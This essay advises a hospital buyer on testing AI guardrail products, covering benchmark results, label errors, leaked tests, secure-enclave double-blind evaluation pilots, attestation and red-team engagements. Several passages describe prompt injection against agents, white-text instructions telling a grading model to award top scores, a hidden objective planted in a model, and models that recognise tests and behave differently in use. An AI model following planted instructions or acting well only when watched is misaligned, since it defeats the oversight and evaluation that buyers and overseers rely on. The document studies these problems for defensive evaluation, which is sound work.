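Waibl and colleagues tested 33 products and general-purpose models from 17 developers. Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. That false-alarm rate depends partly on how the researchers defined "harmless", because they counted a harmless request as harmless even when it was made to look like an attack. A vendor could answer that ordinary users seldom write that way, and that the product is supposed to flag such messages. The hospital can settle the question by checking how many of its patients' messages the product flags.

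Qwen3Guard, a free guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best result on plain harmful requests. It caught 94.9% of them and raised no false alarms. But the test had only 300 harmless requests, all clear-cut, so the true false alarm rate could be about 1% even on requests that easy. At that rate, if 1 message in 1,000 were harmful, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A buyer would need a larger test to measure the false alarm rate more precisely.

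For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 conversations from publicly reported chatbot failures, wrote a corrected version of each, and ran both sets through guardrails and general-purpose models. Their results table labels the share of alarms that were wrong as the false positive rate, which is a different quantity. The table below uses their counts instead.

| Product | Bad conversations flagged, of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, of 68 |
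|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with instructions | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 61 | 5 |

The general-purpose models won easily, but the test favoured them. More than a third of the incidents involved false information, which many content filters are not designed to catch, and the general-purpose models' instructions included the list of hazards that the researchers had drawn up from the same incidents. With only 68 cases, GPT-4o's true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%, around its measured 90%. The versions tested are now old. The result is still a good reason to include a general-purpose model in any trial, since a specialised product that can't beat one is worth buying only if it is faster or cheaper. In the newer tests by Waibl and colleagues,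 the best specialised guardrails caught about as many plainly harmful messages as the best general-purpose models and were typically about five times faster.

Catch rates also vary widely by subject. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on cases that language models had generated from more than 150 real policies. Llama Guard 4, a free guardrail from Meta, caught 76% of the violations about cybersecurity but only 3.4% of those based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Meta may never have meant it to enforce the GDPR, but the low score shows that a general safety product may not help a buyer meet a specific legal duty. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, a company in the same market.

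Agents, AI systems that act through tools such as email and payments, are harder to test. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, found that an older version, Llama Guard 3, flagged 85% of violations in a curated set but only 54% of those from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The second figure comes from 35 written instructions that the guardrail classified one by one, with no agent running. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. Some of the instructions are also violations only because an attacker planted them, so they look innocent out of context.

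Ray also ran a live agent 949 times with each of two other guardrails and 949 times with none. Without a guardrail, 45 attacks succeeded. With the stricter guardrail, only 4 did, but it blocked 78% of the agent's attempted actions, and the agent completed 18% of its tasks, down from 25% without a guardrail. The more lenient one blocked 12% of actions, and 30 attacks succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance.

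When Ray paired 389 runs with and without the lenient guardrail, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of the 22 may be ordinary variation between runs, but blocking one action can also lead an agent to an attack it would otherwise have missed. A test on stored messages cannot detect this, so a buyer with an agent has to test the guardrail and the agent together.

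### Label errors and vendors who re-mark their failures

Every trial scores the product against labels, and some labels are wrong. If 2% of the hospital's "dangerous" answers are safe, a perfect guardrail will appear to miss 2%. The problem is worse in a random sample, where harm is rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers are dangerous and pharmacists wrongly mark 0.5% of the safe ones as dangerous, they will add about 50 false cases to the 10 real ones. The measured miss rate would then mostly reflect the pharmacists' mistakes. The hospital should have a second person check every answer that the first marks as dangerous.

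Vendors often complain about mislabeled benchmark prompts, sometimes rightly. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists prompts labeled "harmful", such as "Tell me a joke about men". Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its product's apparent failures against its own written safety policy. It attributed 77% of the apparent misses to benchmark errors, but only 3% of the false alarms. After these corrections, its smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

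Astroware published its figures from before and after the corrections, which many vendors would not do. It called the corrected figures conservative because it had not reviewed every failure. But it reviewed only failures, and the labels on apparent successes can be wrong too. When a guardrail flags a harmless message that is mislabeled as harmful in the benchmark, the false alarm counts as a success.

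In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 messages labelled harmful, of which 100 are really harmless, and 1,000 correctly labelled harmless. A guardrail fails to flag 95 of the messages labelled harmful and wrongly flags 43 of those labelled harmless. The vendor reviews the 95 unflagged messages and finds that 73 were harmless.

| | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 9.5% | 4.3% |
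| Vendor corrects only the failures | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Someone corrects every label | 2.4% | 6.4% |

The guardrail flagged the other 27 mislabelled messages, so they are false alarms that nobody noticed. Reviewing only failures makes both error rates look better, when one of them is actually worse.

The hospital can avoid most of this by letting the vendor comment on the labelling rules before the trial. If disputes arise afterwards, reviewers should get the disputed cases mixed with a random sample of undisputed ones, without the product's verdicts. They should judge the cases by the hospital's standard, since a vendor's policy may allow a joke that the hospital would not want its chatbot to tell.

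### Leaked tests

Developers can train on a public benchmark by accident as well as on purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes careful steps to keep related messages from being split between the training and test data. It also says the training data included imported benchmark material, used as a model for style and as examples of harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. A buyer should ask whether any of that material came from the seven benchmarks that produced the product's scores.

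Who runs the benchmark also matters. Waibl and colleagues point out that one public ranking of 24 guardrails comes from a vendor whose own guardrails lead most categories. The vendor could choose the test cases and knew them before anyone else did, although this doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong.

If the guardrail runs on the vendor's servers, the trial itself can expose the private test cases. The vendor doesn't receive the labels, but its staff can read the messages and work out most of the labels. The hospital should therefore assume that used cases are no longer secret and keep a fresh batch to test the next version. If a new version does much better on the old cases than on the fresh ones, the vendor has probably tuned it to the old test. Technical methods can also keep a test secret from the vendor while the product runs on it.

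### Products that recognise a test

A product might behave well only while someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

A guardrail vendor could do the same more easily. It knows which account belongs to a prospective customer, and it may notice a sudden burst of dangerous messages. It could then apply a stricter threshold, use a larger and more expensive model, or have staff check the results. Some differences between the tested product and the delivered one have innocent causes, such as a demonstration server that runs a newer version.

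The hospital can test the guardrail through its ordinary account without warning the vendor. It creates fictional patients, spreads the dangerous cases over several weeks of normal traffic, and makes sure none of them can reach a real person. If the guardrail caught 194 of 200 dangerous answers in the announced trial but catches only 170 of 200 in the hidden test, the gap is far too large to be luck, and the hospital should ask for an explanation. The hospital can also have pharmacists label a random sample of live answers each month. If only 1 in 1,000 answers is dangerous, the sample will contain few dangerous ones, but the hospital can still use it to check whether the false alarm rate matches the one in the trial.

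Live checks can also uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear under controlled conditions, even though the developer's staff have much deeper access.

### What outputs cannot show

Buyers cannot learn some facts about a product from its answers, such as whether a guardrail's vendor stores patients' messages, what data the vendor trained it on, or whether the vendor built in an exception for a favored customer. If the exception depends on a long secret phrase, random testing has practically no chance of finding it.

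Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need to do more than question a model and read its answers. With white-box access, which includes the model's weights, they can search for failures more efficiently, study how the model reaches its outputs, and retrain it to see what it can do. With "outside-the-box" access, they can read documents such as the developer's methods and internal test results. *Access Denied* (2025) adds that audits with little access cause many of the disputes over auditors' methods. The soldiers' signed statement in Mexico was one way to limit such disputes, and a vendor can sign a similar one before a guardrail trial.

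The argument has some experimental support. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send the model messages did not. The exercise compared only a few teams on one model. The same paper cites other work in which methods for detecting deception did only slightly better with white-box access than without. It treats access as one of several resources, alongside the amount of data an auditor has and the power of the auditor's tools. Other researchers hold that the access an auditor needs depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer.

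That last view suits buyers best. The hospital needs well-labelled cases to learn how often a guardrail misses overdoses in its own chatbot's answers, and the weights would add little. Letting testers see inside the guardrail would help the hospital learn how it would hold up against a skilled attacker, because they would find weaknesses sooner. The hospital needs documents and an inspection of the vendor's systems to learn how the vendor handles patients' messages.

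A trial can also show that a guardrail lacks information it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studied agents' actions that break a rule because of facts outside the text, so the same message could be allowed in one situation and forbidden in another. When a filter read only the content, 96% of its alarms were correct, but it caught just 40% of the violations. A hospital that got this result would have to give the guardrail the missing facts, such as whether the patient had agreed to share a record, or put the check somewhere else. A stricter threshold would help little.

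## Evaluation that keeps both sides' secrets

A hospital that tests a guardrail on the vendor's servers exposes its test cases. If it ran the guardrail on its own machines instead, the vendor would have to hand over a copy.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, where each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The owner wants to hide how the product works, and the tester wants to hide its test cases and often its methods and metrics. The tester's secrecy matters because a developer who knows the metric can build a product that does well on it and on little else.

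In practice the tester usually takes the risk or holds back its best test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which outsiders could reach only through OpenAI's servers. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested it on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside tester who has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. Testers rely instead on contracts and on companies' promises not to log their messages. A company that makes such a promise in good faith can still break it by accident, and a single forgotten log file may end up in the next model's training data.

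### A neutral party that holds both

The simplest answer is an escrow agent, a neutral party that both sides trust. The vendor sends the agent its guardrail, and the hospital sends its labelled messages. The agent runs the guardrail on the messages, reports the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and deletes everything. Unlike a clean team, which reads a vendor's documents, an escrow agent runs the product itself. This requires a contract and a suitable computer, but no new technology.

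Both sides have to trust the agent a lot. It could leak the guardrail or the test, and the more products it holds, the more attractive it becomes to thieves. It could also run the wrong version, set it up badly or misreport the result, and neither side could tell, since neither has seen both the guardrail and the test. Nor can it easily prove that it has deleted its copies. If the product is too large to move, the agent can take the test to the vendor's data centre and supervise the run there, but it must then ensure that the vendor's machines keep no record of the test.

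The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set up such a service, called AITE, and planned to begin testing in summer 2026. According to NIST's *FAQs*, developers submit models, other organisations submit data, and NIST runs the models on data their developers have not seen and publishes the results. NIST protects the submitted models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a government category for sensitive material that is not secret. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video, so a hospital can't use the service to choose a guardrail yet. NIST also warns that a model's results may not carry over to new data, and that a result is not an endorsement.

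A government agency is a plausible escrow agent because it has little to gain from stealing a guardrail. Few private firms could offer the same reassurance, especially if they also sell testing to the vendor.

### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave can do much of the escrow agent's job. It is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read what is inside. Trask and colleagues describe how the operator of an ordinary computer can cheat a customer by reading the customer's data, or by running a different program from the one requested and sending back false results. Enclaves make both kinds of cheating much harder.

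The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys that key when the enclave stops.

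The hardware uses the signing key for attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave is running. The statement identifies software by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, before handing control to that layer, and the chip signs the list of hashes.

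Before sending any data, each side checks that the signature is genuine and that the hashes match the software it expects. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just chosen, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The report includes a fresh public key, which each side can use to encrypt its files so that only this enclave can decrypt them.

A matching hash doesn't show that the software is safe. The software might contain a way for an administrator to log in, or a line that copies the test to another machine. Reproducible builds address this by having the developers publish the source code and a build process that always gives exactly the same file. Anyone can then build the software, compare hashes and know that the enclave is running the code they have read. The hospital doesn't have to do this itself, because if a hundred people rebuild the software,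 one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

The lowest layer, which includes the chip's own microcode, is closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer. A flaw in any other layer could also let data out. Trask and colleagues therefore claim only that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat an enclave's user, which most users can consider unlikely.

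### The seven steps of a double-blind evaluation

An enclave protects one customer from a cloud company. In a double-blind evaluation it has two customers, and it has to hide the product's internals from the tester and the test from the product's owner.

Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could write a short public program that takes both balances, announces who has more, and deletes everything. Before sending their balances, both would check that the enclave was running exactly that program.

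An AI evaluation is harder because the code that runs the model and the tester's grading code may also contain trade secrets. Neither side wants to approve a program it can't fully read, because the hidden part could leak that side's secrets. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let each side black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an agreed list. Such a list includes adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list, so the other side knows what they can't do without seeing them.

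They set out the procedure in seven steps, using PySyft, a free program from the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. The owner gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester gathers its test cases and grading code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One side starts an enclave, perhaps on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other advantage.
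3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a fake model or test, which the other uses to write and try out its own code.
5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each side reads the other's code, along with evidence that the hidden parts use only permitted functions, and decides whether to approve it.
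7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

Even if the hidden code can't use the network, the result leaves the enclave. A dishonest tester could write grading code that copies some of the weights into the result, and a dishonest owner who receives the result could hide test messages in it. Both sides should agree on a result too small to hide much. Suppose the hospital tests a guardrail on 300 dangerous answers and 10,000 harmless ones, and the enclave releases only the number of misses and the number of false alarms. Those two numbers can carry at most 22 bits of information, about as much as three characters of text.

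### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

In 2024 OpenMined tried an early version of the procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

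With everyone on the same call, writing the test code, approving it and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though nobody had a real secret to protect. With real secrets and lawyers, it would take far longer. Participants also found the process too technical, and some wanted something like the lock icon that browsers show for secure connections.

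In the 2024 pilot, the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would matter for a commercial model. The participants also relied on NVIDIA and Microsoft to check the attestation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the pilot did not reach the main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets from each other.

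The 2026 pilot did use real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

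AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them outside the enclave, so the attestation covered only how the model produced its answers. The staff then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses money from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

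Trask and colleagues give no safety scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method and says nothing about whether Gemini is safe. They also report several ways in which the pilot fell short of their own design:

- Google could not rewrite the model's code to use only open-source functions without a great deal of work. Some proprietary functions remained, so nobody could inspect or restrict all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
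- The operating system inside the enclave had public source code and published hashes, and outsiders had validated its build process. But each build used Google's private signing keys, so nobody else could reproduce it exactly.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more because Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, and had an interest in seeing the prompts. That weakens the argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude against the user. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says flatly that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google could not have seen them without subverting its own system.

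The pilot still made accidental leaks much less likely than they are when prompts go through the ordinary service, and a deliberate leak would have required Google's engineers to do something they could not explain away. A tester that mainly worries about carelessness can be fairly satisfied with this, but one that suspects the owner of cheating should want to use another company's cloud and run only code that the tester can fully restrict.

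Running inside the enclave adds less than 5% to computing time, a figure that Trask and colleagues take from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. As in 2024, they found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single chip, but the largest models need many, and protecting the connections between those chips is left to a later project. The timing of messages between chips might reveal something about a model, according to the paper on the earlier pilot.

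In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body within NIST, agreed to work with OpenMined on confidential evaluation. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) mentions voluntary standards as one aim. A standard procedure would greatly help buyers, because few hospitals could negotiate and review each evaluation from scratch.

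### When the secret is a guardrail

Both pilots sealed a language model. A guardrail is easier to seal in some ways, since many are small enough to fit on one chip. One built entirely from standard open-source libraries would also avoid the problem Google had with its proprietary functions. With the enclave, the vendor also can't change the threshold it chose before the test.

Some guardrails won't work in an enclave. If the product sends each message to another company's model, it needs a network connection, which the enclave is supposed to block. That company would have to put its model in the enclave too, and it may refuse. The hospital would still learn, by asking for a sealed test, that the vendor depends on someone else's model, which vendors don't always disclose.

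The two sides must also negotiate what the hospital may see. The hospital wants to know which overdose recommendations the guardrail missed, so it can add other protection. The vendor may not want to reveal a verdict on every message, because someone with enough verdicts could train a copy of the guardrail or work out how to evade it. A reasonable compromise is to limit the number of test messages, give both sides the error rates, and give only the hospital the list of misses.

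The vendor then can't check whether the hospital labelled its messages correctly. The two sides could appoint an independent pharmacist to relabel a mix of misses and other cases, and tell the vendor only how many of the hospital's original labels were wrong.

For a hospital, an enclave has the further advantage that the vendor never reads patients' messages. Medical researchers already work in a similar way. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical AI on data that never leave the institution holding them. MedPerf has also run encrypted medical imaging models in an enclave. A hospital would still need its lawyers to approve the use of patient data.

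Many buyers don't need any of this. If pharmacists can write 300 new test cases in a few days, the hospital can let the vendors see the old ones and write new ones next year. It can also test five guardrails in the same week, so it uses up the cases only once. Sealing is worth the trouble when the test is expensive to replace, when revealing it would be dangerous, as with questions about making weapons, or when many buyers want to rely on the same test for years.

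### When the secret is an auditor's method

Sometimes the vendor runs the test. A company that sells automated audits may want to hide its grading rules from competitors and from clients who would otherwise prepare for them. The client then has to accept a result from a process it can't see.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers the same problem for agencies that use a language model to help score research grant applications. Applicants who knew the scoring rules could write for the model, so the agency has a reason to keep the rules secret, but then applicants can't tell whether it applied them properly. Bicakci proposes that an enclave score each application and sign a record of it. The record contains the result, along with hashes of the original application, the cleaned-up version that the model read, and the model and scoring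 rules. An appeals board could then check that the agency used the approved rules, left nothing out of the application and didn't change the score afterwards.

A buyer of audits could ask for the same kind of record, which would show that the auditor applied the same rules to every client, including favoured ones. Bicakci stresses that it would not show that the rules were any good, or that the model judged well. A clean team would have to read the rules to find that out.

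Applications may also contain hidden instructions to the model, such as white text on a white page telling it to give the maximum score. An AI system under audit could likewise include instructions to the grader in its answers. Bicakci's design scans for suspicious text before scoring and records what it finds, but no filter will catch everything.

Much of an auditor's method is human judgment, which can't be put into an enclave. A skilled tester reads each answer before deciding what to try next, and a chip can't hash that process as it would a program. Attestation can record what the tester sent to the system and what came back, but it can't establish whether a better tester would have found more.

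### Checking that the delivered product is the tested one

A vendor could pass a sealed test with a slow, strict guardrail and then sell a cheaper one. Bucknall and colleagues point out that owners have a commercial reason to swap versions, because the version that does best in an evaluation may not be the one customers like most. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID number that reveals nothing about it. But the buyer would have to trust whoever assigns the ID, so a hash would be better.

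The enclave can compute the hash during the test and include it in the signed result. The hash should cover everything that affects the verdicts, including the weights, rules, threshold, software and any instructions to a language model. A hash of the weights alone would still match if the vendor raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. The whole product should go into a single hash, because if the vendor published a separate hash of something as short as a threshold, anyone could find the threshold by hashing every likely value until one matched.

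If the vendor delivers the guardrail as files, the hospital can hash them and compare the result with the hash of the tested version. Any update changes the hash, even a spelling correction, so the contract should specify which changes require a new test. Most guardrails run on the vendor's servers, however, so the hospital has no files to hash, and the vendor could quote the correct hash while running something else.

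*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the product in an enclave after the test as well as during it. In the optional first stage, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the compressed version to the original. In the second, an enclave tests the model and publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the result. In the third, customers use the model inside an enclave that runs it only if the model's hash matches the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the customer's message, the model and the test result.

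If the guardrail later let through an overdose recommendation, the hospital could prove to a regulator that the audited version had done so. The vendor couldn't blame an old version or claim that the hospital had altered the records.

The researchers built a prototype that ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's enclaves. At the time, these enclaves could use only ordinary processors, not the faster graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run AI models. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table's last column gives the results on one of them, a general-knowledge test called MMLU.

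| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Processor without enclave, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without enclave, full model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the enclave, a 200-token answer would take nearly two minutes, compared with about one second on the GPU (tokens are the pieces of words that language models process). The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of processor cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU, based on the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' table. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this is the ratio for processors without an enclave.

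Most of the overhead came from using CPUs, so it should fall sharply on GPUs that support enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times, while NVIDIA's figure is under 5%. A buyer should ask the vendor to measure the overhead on the actual product.

The accuracy column shows that the compressed model was right noticeably less often than the full one. The signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A vendor that tests a compressed guardrail should therefore deliver that version or test the full one separately.

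*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer spot-check a vendor's computation. It is designed for models that are too large for an enclave and for secret models that the vendor has fine-tuned, or trained further, on the customer's data. The vendor trains or runs the model at full speed on ordinary machines, but divides the work into blocks and gives the customer a hash of the numbers that pass from each block to the next. The vendor can't change those numbers later without changing the hashes. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them and compares the results.

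The chance of catching a vendor depends on how much it cheats. If 10% of the blocks are false and the hospital checks 20 at random, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one block in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to 2%. Spot checks will therefore probably expose a vendor that skipped most of the training or switched to a cheaper model, but miss a small, deliberate change. The customer's enclave also allows for small rounding differences between machines, so a vendor could hide very slight changes within that margin. Jin and colleagues report that the system adds little to training time.

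A vendor can also use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that a model matching the commitment produced that answer from the message it received. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust a chip manufacturer.

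These proofs are slow to generate. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 100-token answer could take up to 25 hours. Bicakci also considers the method too computationally demanding for large language models at present. It may be practical sooner for small guardrails. If the time fell in proportion to model size, a classifier with 130 million parameters would need about nine seconds per verdict, which is too slow for live chat but fast enough to prove a random sample of verdicts each night. Buyers would need measurements before relying on that estimate.

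Researchers are trying to reduce these costs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) rejects the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical at the largest scale. It deals with proving how much computing went into training a model, a measure regulators use to decide which models need oversight, so its argument doesn't help a hospital check a guardrail's daily verdicts. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed using enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and physical sensors to check AI systems without full access to them.

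A hospital that can't get any of these from its vendor can use a simpler check. During the sealed test, the enclave gives the hospital the guardrail's exact scores on 50 harmless messages. Each month the hospital sends a few of these messages through its live account, mixed with ordinary traffic, and compares the new scores with the originals. If the vendor says the product hasn't changed but the scores differ by more than rounding, the hospital should ask why. This check is weaker than attestation because a vendor that recognised the messages could send them to the old version.

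### Who houses the machine

Every method that uses an enclave depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. In 2025 researchers extracted such keys from machines they had physical access to. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that someone with a stolen key could sign false attestation reports for software running with no protection. The reports looked genuine and came from machines with current security updates.

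An enclave is meant to protect data from other software on the machine and from an operator who works through software. Intel and AMD, which make enclaves, consider physical attacks out of scope, so both sides in a sealed evaluation still have to trust whoever houses the machine.

The vendor shouldn't host the machine if the hospital suspects that the vendor would cheat, and the hospital shouldn't host it if the vendor fears that its weights would be stolen. In the Gemini pilot, the machine was in Google's cloud. Two parties that distrust each other would do better to use a large cloud company that owns neither the product nor the test and has a reputation to lose. A valid signature doesn't by itself show where the chip is. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of enclaves have begun to check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only machines on an approved list.

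Enclaves therefore still need an escrow agent, but the agent's job is much smaller. The agent no longer needs to see either secret or run the test. It only has to prevent physical tampering with the machine, which a data centre does anyway.

The two sides could also repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues explain that this makes a false result less likely, because forging all the reports would require breaking every type of chip. But it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one type would expose the secrets. A hospital with replaceable test cases and a vendor with a widely copied model might accept that trade-off, but the owner of a test about weapons should not.

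### Bad tests inside enclaves

Even a perfect enclave does not improve the test it runs. If the hospital's 300 dangerous answers all concern the same three medicines, attestation will prove that the guardrail did well on those three, but the hospital will learn nothing about how it handles any others. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Sealing a test helps only with the second question, by proving which test ran on which product.

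Secrecy can even make a bad test last longer. Outsiders find and report wrong labels and duplicate questions in public benchmarks, but they can't check a sealed one. The test also has to stay hidden from the vendor, who has the most reason to look for mistakes.

The tester can make up for some of this. It can let an independent expert read the whole test in confidence and publish a short opinion on its quality. It can also run a known good product and a known bad one through the same enclave. If both score nearly the same as the vendor's guardrail, the test doesn't separate good products from bad ones, and the vendor's score is little evidence of quality.

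The tester should also publish a hash of its test before the first run, then release the test once it is too old to use. Anyone could then confirm that the released test was the original and look for errors in it. Vendors that lost business because of a bad question would at least find out, and that prospect gives the tester a reason to be careful. A test about weapons could never be released, so it would have to rely on the independent expert.

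Sealing also doesn't stop a vendor from taking several tests and reporting only the best result. A public log of every run would reveal this. Schnabl and colleagues publish attested results to such a log, but the vendor and tester in a private evaluation can agree to keep their results out of it.

Sealing a test inside an enclave only partly solves the problem of products that recognise when they are being tested. The enclave prevents the vendor's staff from intervening and the product from looking up which customer is asking, but a model can still notice that the messages look artificial. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests could appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently in use. Apollo argues that outside testers need deeper access, including to a model's internals.

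An enclave might provide that access without revealing the weights, since both sides could approve code that examines the model's internal activity and reports only a summary. The Gemini pilot didn't include this, and AVERI graded only the model's answers. For an ordinary guardrail, the hospital can reduce the problem more simply by using real past messages in the sealed test, since they look like everyday traffic.

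## Red-teaming under confidentiality agreements

Enclaves can't replace skilled human testers, so vendors also hire red teams, usually under a confidentiality agreement that covers the findings. The buyer receives a summary, which the vendor often wrote or approved.

### How an engagement runs

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's overdose guardrail commissions a red team. The vendor chooses and pays the testers, so they have a reason to please it, and a vendor that has worked with several teams knows which one finds the least. The vendor may also want extra help rather than a check on its claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes assessors who test a developer's conclusions with their own methods from those who add expertise or staff to the developer's internal team. The second kind can do excellent work, but the hospital shouldn't count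 it as an independent check.

The vendor and the team then negotiate access, time and rules. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, though it also suggests telling them about known weaknesses so that they don't waste time rediscovering them. The rules set out which attacks count and what is off limits. Some limits are sensible, such as barring testers from reading real patients' messages. But a vendor that knows its guardrail is weak in Spanish can exclude Spanish, and one that wants few findings can limit testing to two days.

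Too little time can also make a serious failure look minor. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The testers found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could do nothing with them. If they had run out of time then, they would have reported the flaws as harmless. After more work, they turned the flaws into an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let someone impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

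When testing ends, the team sends the vendor a draft report. The vendor may correct mistakes, but it can also argue that a severe failure was out of scope, press for a lower severity rating, or ask the testers to explain a finding by phone and leave it out of the report.

The vendor then repairs the failures it accepts. A narrow repair blocks only the exact messages in the report, so slight variations still get through. The team should retest the version that customers will receive, using new variations. If the contract doesn't fund a retest, the vendor can mark its own repairs "resolved".

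Finally, the vendor prepares a summary for buyers, and it can describe only the last round of testing, after the repairs, or publish only the best of several reports. The hospital should therefore ask for a list of every red-team engagement in the past two years, including any that ended early, and get the summary directly from the testers.

### What the summary must contain

A summary needs seven facts before the hospital can judge the result. The examples below are invented.

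| Fact | Example | What the vendor could otherwise hide |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | Three testers, 120 hours in total over two weeks | The test lasted an afternoon |
| Access | What a patient has, plus the guardrail's score for each answer | The testers had too little information to find much |
| Version | 4.2, with a threshold of 0.7 | The team tested a stricter product than the one on sale |
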